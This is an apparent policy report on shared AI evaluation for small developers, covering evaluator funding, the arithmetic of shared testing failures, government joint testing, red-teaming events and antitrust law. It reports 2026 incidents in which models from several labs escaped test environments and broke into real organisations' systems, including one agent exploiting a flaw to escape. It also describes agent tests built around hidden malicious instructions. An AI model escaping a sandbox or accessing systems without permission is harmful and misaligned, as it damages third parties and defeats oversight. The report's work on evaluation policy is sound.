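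One proposal is to separate payment from the choice of evaluator. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common AI Assessment Fund that the leading companies would pay into. A voluntary fund would depend on companies continuing to contribute. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is funded through a separate trust, but it can't continue unless Meta keeps topping up the trust. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a compulsory fee that companies would pay into a fund managed by a third party. That would be more dependable, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

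Brundage and colleagues also suggest requiring evaluators to disclose their financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between a developer and an auditor. Many of these researchers work for evaluators, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from greater demand for audits. But the rules would also restrict their own employers, which makes the advice easier to trust.

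A shared evaluator for small developers might be more independent than one that serves a few large ones. If it had 30 small clients, losing one would cost it little revenue, as is true of audit firms with many clients. But if the clients ran the pool together, they could all press for easier tests, and having many clients would not protect the evaluator's independence.

### Who gets served

The available evidence suggests that the largest developers take up most of the outside evaluators' time. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all large companies, as its partners in trial risk assessments. The four developers that had trouble with Irregular's tests in 2026 are also among the richest in the field. METR chose not to evaluate even OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity, so a start-up would probably struggle to get an evaluation.

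Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow faster than supply. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

This evidence does not prove that small developers ask for evaluations and fail to get them. The mapping of 519 evaluations covers only the system cards of advanced models, so it could not include a ten-person company's evaluator. There seems to be no public count of how many small developers have approached an evaluator or how many could not get an evaluation, and some may never have asked for one.

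Evaluators also have a good reason to begin with the largest companies, whose models are usually the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous. A few weeks of METR's time would probably do more good at OpenAI than at a start-up that has adapted a two-year-old model to answer questions about tax. A small developer that releases a powerful model openly is an exception, because it can't take the model back if someone later finds a dangerous flaw.

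What a pool could do depends on what caused the shortage. METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments, so a group of start-ups could not get to the front of its queue by collecting money. Ten start-ups might together offer a contract large enough to interest a commercial testing firm that would ignore each of them alone. But if the firm had no spare testers, the contract would only take time away from its other clients. To increase the total amount of testing, a pool would have to train new evaluators or bring in people who now do other work.

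### One fault at several developers

In the summer of 2026, a fault at one shared tester affected several of the world's largest AI companies. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the company to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six runs involved a test environment built by Irregular.

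The environments should have had no internet connection, but they had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional company they were supposed to attack also had the same name as a real website.

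Other developers then reported similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a case on 5 August and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular called it exactly the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular confirmed that these breaches were part of the same issue as the other developers' incidents and said it had told the developers involved in late July.

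Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies whose models reached the internet during Irregular's tests. The much better known attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. According to Reuters, an OpenAI agent got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Irregular had left a connection open by mistake.

The companies took responsibility to very different degrees. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed but that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Google argued that it had no need to announce the incidents because Gemini had stopped by itself and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular said it had fixed all known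 problems on its side.

Anthropic's position seems the most reasonable, because the developers could have caught the fault themselves. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who was taken aback that the developers had not monitored their models in real time. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

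Small developers would find such a fault even harder to catch. Anthropic found this one because it had the staff and tools to search more than 140,000 records. A start-up that hires a tester because it has no evaluators of its own would struggle to check the tester's work.

The incidents concerned the safety of the tests, and they don't show that Irregular misjudged how dangerous any model was. But a scoring error could spread in the same way, and it would be harder to notice because no outside company would be broken into.

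### The arithmetic of shared failure

A simple example shows what sharing does to the risk of a shared failure. Suppose six developers each need one evaluation, and any tester's method has a 5% chance of being faulty. If all six use the same tester, one fault spoils all six evaluations. If each uses a separate tester and the faults are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.05 multiplied by itself six times:

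0.05⁶ ≈ 0.000000016, or about 0.0000016%

| | One shared tester | Six separate testers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty evaluations | 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 5% | 26% |
| Chance that all six are faulty | 5% | 0.0000016% |

Sharing a tester does not change the average number of faulty evaluations, but faults become rarer and each one affects many more developers. With separate testers, there is about a one in four chance that at least one developer gets a bad evaluation, but only about a one in 64 million chance that all of them do.

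If six developers share one evaluator, a faulty method can lead to failures in all six models at once. Whether this matters depends on the harm. If each failure means that one chatbot gives bad advice, six at once are about six times as bad as one, and sharing an evaluator is as risky on average as using six separate ones. If the six models together serve most of a market, or if attackers could use the same weakness against all of them, a joint failure may be far worse than six separate ones. Separate evaluators also make faults easier to spot. When five find a danger in similar models and the sixth finds nothing, someone will probably ask why. A shared evaluator with a faulty method gives every model the same clean report, so there is no discrepancy to notice.

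The figure of one in 64 million is far too optimistic, though, because testers are not independent. They read the same research, hire from the same small group and often use the same public test sets. If six testers all rely on one test set, and that set has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all six fail together is at least 1%. Hiring more testers would not bring it below 1% unless some used different methods.

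A shared tester also has an important advantage: it can correct an error once for everyone. Suppose each of the six developers has a 10% chance of noticing that its evaluation is faulty. With separate testers, a faulty evaluation has a 10% chance of being caught. With a shared tester that passes every warning on to all its clients, the chance that at least one of the six notices is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

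The expected number of uncaught faulty evaluations then falls from 0.27 with separate testers (0.3 × 0.9) to about 0.16 with a shared tester (0.3 × 0.53). Sharing would therefore reduce the average harm, although a joint failure would still be possible.

The events of 2026 support this argument up to a point. Anthropic's search uncovered the fault, and Irregular told the other developers within days. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests. Different faults at six separate testers would each have had to be found separately. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a common set of practices. It asked them to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model plainly what it may not touch, and watch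 the test as it happens so that they can stop it.

But several developers with far more staff than any start-up failed to notice the problem for about three months, so 10% may be too high a guess for a small developer's chance of noticing a fault. If none of the six developers can judge an evaluation, that chance is close to zero under either arrangement, and the shared tester has no advantage.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models until the new practices were in place. A large company can continue its own tests during such a pause, but a small developer with no other tester would have to delay its release or go ahead without an evaluation.

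A pool could reduce both problems by paying a second tester, with different methods, to repeat some of the work. This keeps the cost down, because repeating any one of the six evaluations could reveal a fault they all share. If six separate testers had done the evaluations, the pool would have to repeat all six to get the same protection.

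## Government-run joint tests of AI systems

A second tester is only useful if somebody can work out why its results differ from the first tester's. Government AI institutes have practised this since 2024 by running the same tests on the same models and comparing scores. Governments have also organised joint tests that involve companies more directly, including red-teaming events in the United States and Asia where members of the public attacked AI systems, and a programme in Singapore that paired organisations using AI with specialist testers.

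The institutes belong to a network of ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes chose familiar public tests of ordinary skills because they wanted to compare their methods.

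Singapore's institute initially scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school maths problems, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their programs picked out the final answer and to the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. A developer working alone would have had little reason to suspect that 89.9% was wrong.

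The scores on a reading test differed for another reason. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, which shows whether a model will make one up. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model answers is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Britain's institute got a score of 73.3, Singapore's got 77.5 and the American one got 82.7. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent more time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. All three scores are valid, because each describes what the model can do with a certain amount of help. But on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a tester who gave the model too little help could miss a dangerous ability. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores and agreeing on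 methods before a test begins.

### Sharing out the languages

Later exercises drew on the institutes' different languages. In early 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of two open models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some members also brought in experts from outside government offices. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names researchers at Data61, a unit of the national science agency, CSIRO.

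An exercise published in July 2025 tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, call it the network's largest. Nine of the ten members took part; the United States did not, though the testers used software its institute had written. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information:

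1. The institutes chose 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets. Some asked the agent to do harm directly. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, or were innocent but easy to carry out carelessly.
2. They translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into eight languages, usually by machine first, and native speakers checked the results. Canada's institute handled Farsi, Kenya's Kiswahili and Singapore's Hindi, for example.
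3. Singapore's institute ran the main tests on its platform, Moonshot, and had two further AI models judge whether the agents had behaved safely.
4. People at the institutes labelled the results by hand and compared their labels with the AI judges' verdicts.

The report doesn't name the models. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. English was slightly safer overall, but there was no consistent pattern across languages. Each model also did the tasks only once per language. If the tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 50% would have this margin of error:

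1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 156) ≈ 0.078

That is about eight percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages mean little.

AI judges disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that used an AI judge to save money would therefore get its least reliable results in some of the languages for which it would also struggle to find human testers.

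Native speakers also corrected a misleading result. Both agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English on some tasks with hidden malicious instructions. Canada's team read the records and found that the agents often couldn't finish the harmful task because they failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

The other half of the exercise covered hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 challenges, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The analysts found signs of faults in the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

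Sharing the analysis among several institutes did not prevent mistakes. The statistical section reports that Model E got worse at higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, and that Model F did not. The summary of findings reverses the two models.

### What a small institute gained

Kenya's institute is the best example of a small partner gaining something it would have struggled to produce alone. In 2024 the American institute included Swahili in a test of 14 languages, but gave the model worked examples only in English. In 2025 Kenya's team examined how two agents behaved in Swahili. One agent agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. The other often switched to English partway through a task.

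Kenya could have translated a public test set without the network, much as Gaikwad tested six languages on a laptop. But the network also gave Kenya a working test platform, simulated tools, labelling instructions and results from eight other languages for comparison.

In return, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks that the other institutes used, whereas small police agencies can do little for a large city force. Some of the tasks mentioned Safaricom and its mobile-money service, M-Pesa, which Singapore's team replaced with Airtel and Airtel Money for the Hindi version. A small developer with rare local knowledge could likewise be valuable to a pool, even if it had no money to contribute.

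Nobody seems to have measured whether staff at Kenya's institute or any other became better evaluators. The 2025 report concludes that the exercise helped participants understand how to test agents, but the participants wrote the report themselves. Kenya's section recommends investing in annotators who are fluent in Swahili, which suggests that one exercise had not met that need.

South Korea comes closest to showing lasting capacity. In the 2025 exercise, its institute ran variations on a test that Singapore managed. A year later, the two institutes each built a complete system for testing agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) lists the chance to share expertise among the benefits. The Korean institute may have been able to do this work anyway, but it clearly had the skills by 2026.

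Baek and colleagues also show that agreeing on a test doesn't guarantee the same results. The two institutes used the same 12 scenarios, such as handling a refund without revealing private notes about the customer. Three models attempted each scenario ten times in each system. The table gives the share of completed attempts in which a model did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

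| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points, which is encouraging. But Model B completed Singapore's scenarios correctly and safely 35 times out of 60 in one system and 21 times out of 60 in the other. The model that met more of the criteria for correct work on South Korea's scenarios also differed between the two systems. A developer choosing between Models A and B might have picked a different one depending on which institute's results it used.

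Both institutes used the same AI model to play the human user and score the results, so an error by that model could have affected both sets of tests. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the records and found some cases where the scoring model had misread what happened.

### The network in 2026

The network now puts more effort into written guidance. Its American member hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain then became coordinator. The network finished its first good-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

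*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the guide is meant to help outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, keep records and find errors. The network's members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents. They do not appear to have announced another network-wide joint test since July 2025.

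In published guidance, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide what decision the test should inform, begin with a light test, and go deeper only if it finds something. A free guide could reach many more small developers than a joint test among ten governments, though someone still has to run the test. The American survey of small police agencies also gives some reason to think that published guidance helps.

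Written guidance also cannot give testers access to models. The joint exercises relied heavily on open models and avoided the harder problem of testing a company's model before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the American government reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. This affected Britain's institute, which the article calls the best-funded agency of its kind.

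The United States reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expected his institute to be able to test the latest models but warned against assuming that such arrangements are permanent. A smaller institute can hardly rely on access that Britain can lose so easily.

### Public red-teaming events

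The institutes share professional evaluators, while public red-teaming events recruit people from outside the field. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three such events that the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised with government partners in late 2024.

The first test took place online in September and October, as part of a pilot by NIST, the American standards institute. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models fail in everyday settings by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

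The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a three-day event at a cybersecurity conference in October. The testers worked in two teams and attacked office software from four organisations, including systems that generate video or answer questions about documents. They looked for six types of harm and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers. The online event was a sensible way to find talent, since a small developer could not easily hold a contest for hundreds of people.

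The third event, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Testers looked for bias and other harms that depend on local culture. Singapore's government is using the data to develop new tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the event in its discussion of cultural blind spots, so the findings have reached at least some large developers.

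The organisers argue that such events provide meaningful support to small and medium-sized companies. This is plausible, because application developers get testers they did not have to recruit. But the paper doesn't report how many flaws were found, how large the four product owners were, or any evidence that they fixed anything. The owners also applied to take part and had to meet the organisers' criteria, so they were probably more willing than most to have their products tested. People from Humane Intelligence and IMDA co-wrote the paper, and they have reason to speak well of such events.

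### Singapore's pairing programme

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gave each organisation a more tailored test. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the results in May. According to TechNode Global, they matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications, in industries including finance and healthcare, with 16 specialist testing firms. More than 100 people took part.

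Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside organisation had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it. A hospital's AI tool, for example, may connect a language model to patient records, and testing the model alone would not reveal a fault in that connection. The rules include nothing about fees, so it is unclear who paid the testers and hard to judge whether small companies could afford the same service without government help.

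The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. The organisation deploying the system has to provide some of that expertise, because a testing firm may not know what counts as a dangerous mistake in a particular clinic or bank.

In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for training, common standards, accreditation of testers and cheaper tools. They wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system. The later comparison between Singapore and South Korea shows how difficult that is, even for institutes that planned their test together. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained that testing is costly and complex for organisations without AI expertise or large security budgets. Testing firms would gain from some of these changes,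 but small developers do lack the expertise and budgets he described.

The organisers responded with a draft Starter Kit, voluntary guidelines on testing for four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. They also turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes it as still matching builders and deployers with testers.

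### Who kept the capacity

None of the three arrangements included long enough follow-up to measure what participants could do afterwards. The best available guide to what they learned is who did the testing, since people usually learn more from running a test than from receiving its results.

| Arrangement | Who did the testing | What probably lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Network's joint tests | Institutes' own staff and researchers | Skills and contacts at the institutes; public methods |
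| Public red-teaming events | Members of the public | Experience among the testers; methods and data held by the organisers |
| Singapore's pairing programme | Outside testing firms | Skills at the testing firms; some knowledge of testing at the deployers |

The network's tests are the most likely to have given participants lasting evaluation capacity, because the institutes' staff prepared tasks, labelled results and looked for errors. But the institutes already employed people to evaluate AI. A start-up whose engineers are fully occupied with its product could not take part in the same way.

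After the public events, the testers dispersed. A company that changed its software the following month would have needed to find new testers or wait for another event. In Singapore's pilot, requiring an outside tester made the results more independent but gave the testing firms most of the practice. Resaro, one of those firms, could use what it learned with later customers. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a five-level method of rating AI systems and case studies that include work connected to the pilot.

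That is not necessarily a bad result for a small developer, which can manage without its own testers if it can reliably use someone else's. Singapore's sandbox comes closer to offering that reliable access than a single event does, because it is still running. Whether it gives small developers lasting capacity depends on whether they can return when their products change and how much they would have to pay.

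## Where public enforcement bodies differ from private firms

Three of the six cases involve public bodies and the other three involve private firms. Public enforcement bodies have legal power to investigate, approve or penalise, as the police agencies and medicines regulators do. Most of the government AI institutes only test and advise, although the EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

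| Case | What they shared | What improved | What didn't improve, or nobody measured | Who kept the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small audit firms | Specialists, training, technology and sometimes a brand | Fewer faulty accounts and inspection deficiencies | How much of the gain came from ambitious firms choosing to join | Each audit firm |
| Small police agencies | Officers, equipment and intelligence | Contact between agencies; members' own ratings of drug cases | Drug arrests did not rise; few studies measured effects on crime | The task force commander in joint cases, the home agency in others |
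| Medicines regulators | Assessors, inspectors and reports | Training; regulators' own ratings of their capacity | Few regulators saw faster approvals; nobody tested assessors' skills | Each national regulator |
| European financial firms | Auditors and evidence; testers, in pooled attacks | Access to audits too big for one firm | Savings and flaws fixed; pooled attacks have no public results | Each financial firm |
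| Outside evaluators of AI | A common contractor, without a formal pool | Large developers' access to expertise | Small developers' access; whether models became safer | Each AI developer |
| Government-run joint tests | Staff, languages and test platforms | Scoring errors found and methods compared | Lasting skills; whether companies fixed flaws | Each institute for its findings, each product's owner for repairs |

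Only the police put joint work under a single commander. The other organisations shared the work but then made decisions separately, some for legal reasons and others for commercial ones.

### Legal power stops at the border

A police officer's power of arrest usually covers a particular town, county or state. In many American states, an officer who crosses that boundary to help a neighbouring force brings skill and equipment but has little more power there than an ordinary citizen. Similarly, a Zimbabwean medicines assessor can evaluate a dossier for Zambia but can't license the product there.

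Private firms rarely have this problem. If one testing company lends a virologist to another, they need only a contract that covers the work, the pay and the confidentiality of the results. A developer has the right to test its own model, so it can choose who does the testing.

Police agencies use two main legal devices to get round the limits:

- In a mutual aid agreement, agencies promise in advance to help one another on request. The agreement normally settles who commands, who pays and who is liable if a visiting officer injures somebody. Whether the visitor can make arrests depends on the agreement and on state law.
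- In cross-deputisation, one agency gives its own authority to another agency's officers. A county sheriff might swear in a town's officers as deputies, for example, so that they can make arrests anywhere in the county.

Both devices need a law that permits them, and the sheriff can't hand out powers that the sheriff's office doesn't have.

An agency can also refer a case to another agency instead of sharing staff. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* describes two mergers of asphalt businesses that the US Justice Department referred to the states in which they would reduce competition. New York and Pennsylvania both investigated one of the mergers but reached separate settlements, under which the companies had to sell four facilities. The department took no action of its own. Referral saves federal staff time but adds to the states' workload,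 so it creates no new capacity by itself.

Lawmakers can pool legal authority. For some medicines, the European Commission grants a single licence that is valid in every EU country. ZaZiBoNa's members have not done this, so their joint recommendation still leads to separate national decisions. A medicines regulator can't make that recommendation binding by signing a contract, whereas an AI start-up could promise to obey a shared evaluation team's verdict. But if several competing start-ups made that promise together, they might face problems under competition law.

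### What competitors may tell one another

Regulators don't risk losing customers by sharing their methods with each other, as competing firms might. They do still have rivalries. For example, American state and federal enforcers have publicly disagreed about several recent mergers.

Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, limits cooperation between private firms, in addition to this commercial caution. American courts treat an agreement between rivals to fix prices as illegal, whatever its purpose. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from dangerous work.

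Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical information about threats from information about what companies plan to sell. The ratings in this table simplify its distinctions.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Usual risk |
|---|---|
| Attack methods, model flaws, signs of misuse and defences | Low |
| Reports of safety incidents | Low |
| Results of a joint test | Low, if members share only what the test requires |
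| Common technical standards | Moderate, because a standard can shut out other firms |
| Abilities of unreleased models and spending on training | Higher |
| Release dates, or an agreement to slow development | High |
| Prices, costs, customers and business plans | High |

If one start-up tells the members of a pool that a certain kind of Swahili prompt gets past its filters, the others can check their own models, and competition is unlikely to suffer. But telling them that it will launch in March at half the usual price gives its rivals information they could use to avoid competing.

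A rule that no member may release a model until the shared team approves it would be legally riskier. It might prevent a dangerous release, but it is also an agreement between competitors about when to sell their products. A court might accept it if the members had a small share of the market and the rule covered only severe dangers. It would be legally safer for the team to report its findings and let each developer decide alone whether to release, but a reckless member could then ignore the findings.

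*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) suggested that an independent third party could carry out red-teaming to ease antitrust concerns. This works only if the third party doesn't become a channel between rivals. Recent American cases about hotel pricing software show how that can happen. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through a shared program. The hotels allegedly gave the program current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, knew their competitors were doing the same, and mostly followed its recommendations. In 2025 another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas.

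Lawyers read the two decisions differently. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that both apply the same test, which is whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty and notes that the allegations in the two cases differed. Both cases are about prices, so they apply to safety testing only by analogy. Still, a shared tester would be wise to circulate attack methods among its clients but keep each client's launch plans in a separate file.

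### The American position in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" of antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations". The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers.

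The Justice Department, which shares responsibility for antitrust with the FTC, was more open to discussion. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that officials were considering updating 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. Under that guidance, properly designed exchanges of technical threat information are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the department's antitrust work, offered to meet any leading AI lab and said none had asked.

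By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. No exemption for AI safety cooperation appears to have become law by late November.

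Few competition specialists seem to want an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about one. Most opposed it but would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The report is a collection of opinions rather than a survey, since the Chamber did not name the respondents or count their answers.

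The agencies are revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A pool of small developers could also seek guidance on its specific plan before starting work. It would describe the plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. One of the Chamber's experts has asked for prompt replies to such requests.

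Neither form gives complete protection, because guidance governs only what the agencies choose to enforce. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies heavily on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay, and no court has decided whether those replies amount to an agreement. Such plaintiffs would have much weaker grounds to sue a pool that only tested models.

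An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some protection in lawsuits. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and members who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple damages. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this protection as only partial for agreements to slow development. The Act would probably suit joint testing better, since testing is a normal part of research.

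The uncertainty has not stopped the largest developers from cooperating. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Smaller companies worry more about being left out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns among lawmakers. Gomez has a commercial interest in opposing his larger rivals, but the concern is reasonable. If the largest developers agreed on a test that only they could afford, a waiver might hurt the small developers that pooling is supposed to help.

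### The European position

EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination without a formal agreement, that restrict competition. As Mayer Brown explains, European enforcers can therefore pursue an exchange of information without proving an agreement. Developers that discussed their launch plans at a red-teaming meeting could face enforcement action even if they signed nothing.

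A cooperation agreement can also be lawful in the EU if it brings technical progress or similar gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A standing exemption covers many joint research agreements, including those for technical testing, if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%. Small developers should meet that limit more easily than the largest companies, but they have to judge for themselves whether they satisfy the other conditions.

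The EU does not appear to have proposed an exemption for AI safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust official sees competition as reducing the risks of AI. An official with that view is unlikely to welcome a coordinated slowdown, but might still accept joint safety tests.

### Money and motive

Police task forces depend heavily on grants, and the funder's priorities can matter more than the members' own. A small department may join because money is available for drug investigations, although its residents worry more about burglary. A private pool has to persuade its members that it is worth paying for, which makes it more responsive to them but may also lead it to offer tests they are likely to pass.

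Reputation can counter this temptation, as it does in audit networks whose members share a name. Public bodies have reputations too, but a resident who distrusts the local police can't easily switch to a competitor.

Public bodies do not always rely on public budgets, or private ones on fees. Medicines regulators, for example, charge companies fees, while METR, a private organisation, relies on donations. An evaluator's behaviour probably depends more on who can cut off its money than on whether it is public or private.

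A draft American bill mixes the two systems. Anthropic has been pitching it to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 Politico report. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the leading developers. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators could still be lenient in the hope of another contract.

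### Who answers for a mistake

The draft bill would leave the power to stop a model with public authorities. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain severe harms would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

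The bill would let private evaluators work for several developers but require a judge's approval for the most drastic step. The public can hold a government department to account in ways it can't hold a contractor. A department must act within its legal powers and usually has to give reasons for its decisions, which a company can challenge in court.

Public bodies repeat some of one another's work partly because these duties require each body to be able to explain its own decisions. If Namibia refused a medicine on the advice of a Zimbabwean assessor, it would still have to defend the refusal under Namibian law, and its defence would be weak if nobody in Namibia understood the assessor's reasons.

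A private firm answers mainly to its customers, its investors and the courts. If a start-up released a harmful model after a shared tester had missed the danger, injured customers would probably seek compensation from the start-up. The start-up could try to recover its losses from the tester, but professional services contracts often cap how much a client can recover. European financial firms share audits by contract, but they also answer to regulators.

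### Shared experts under the EU AI Act

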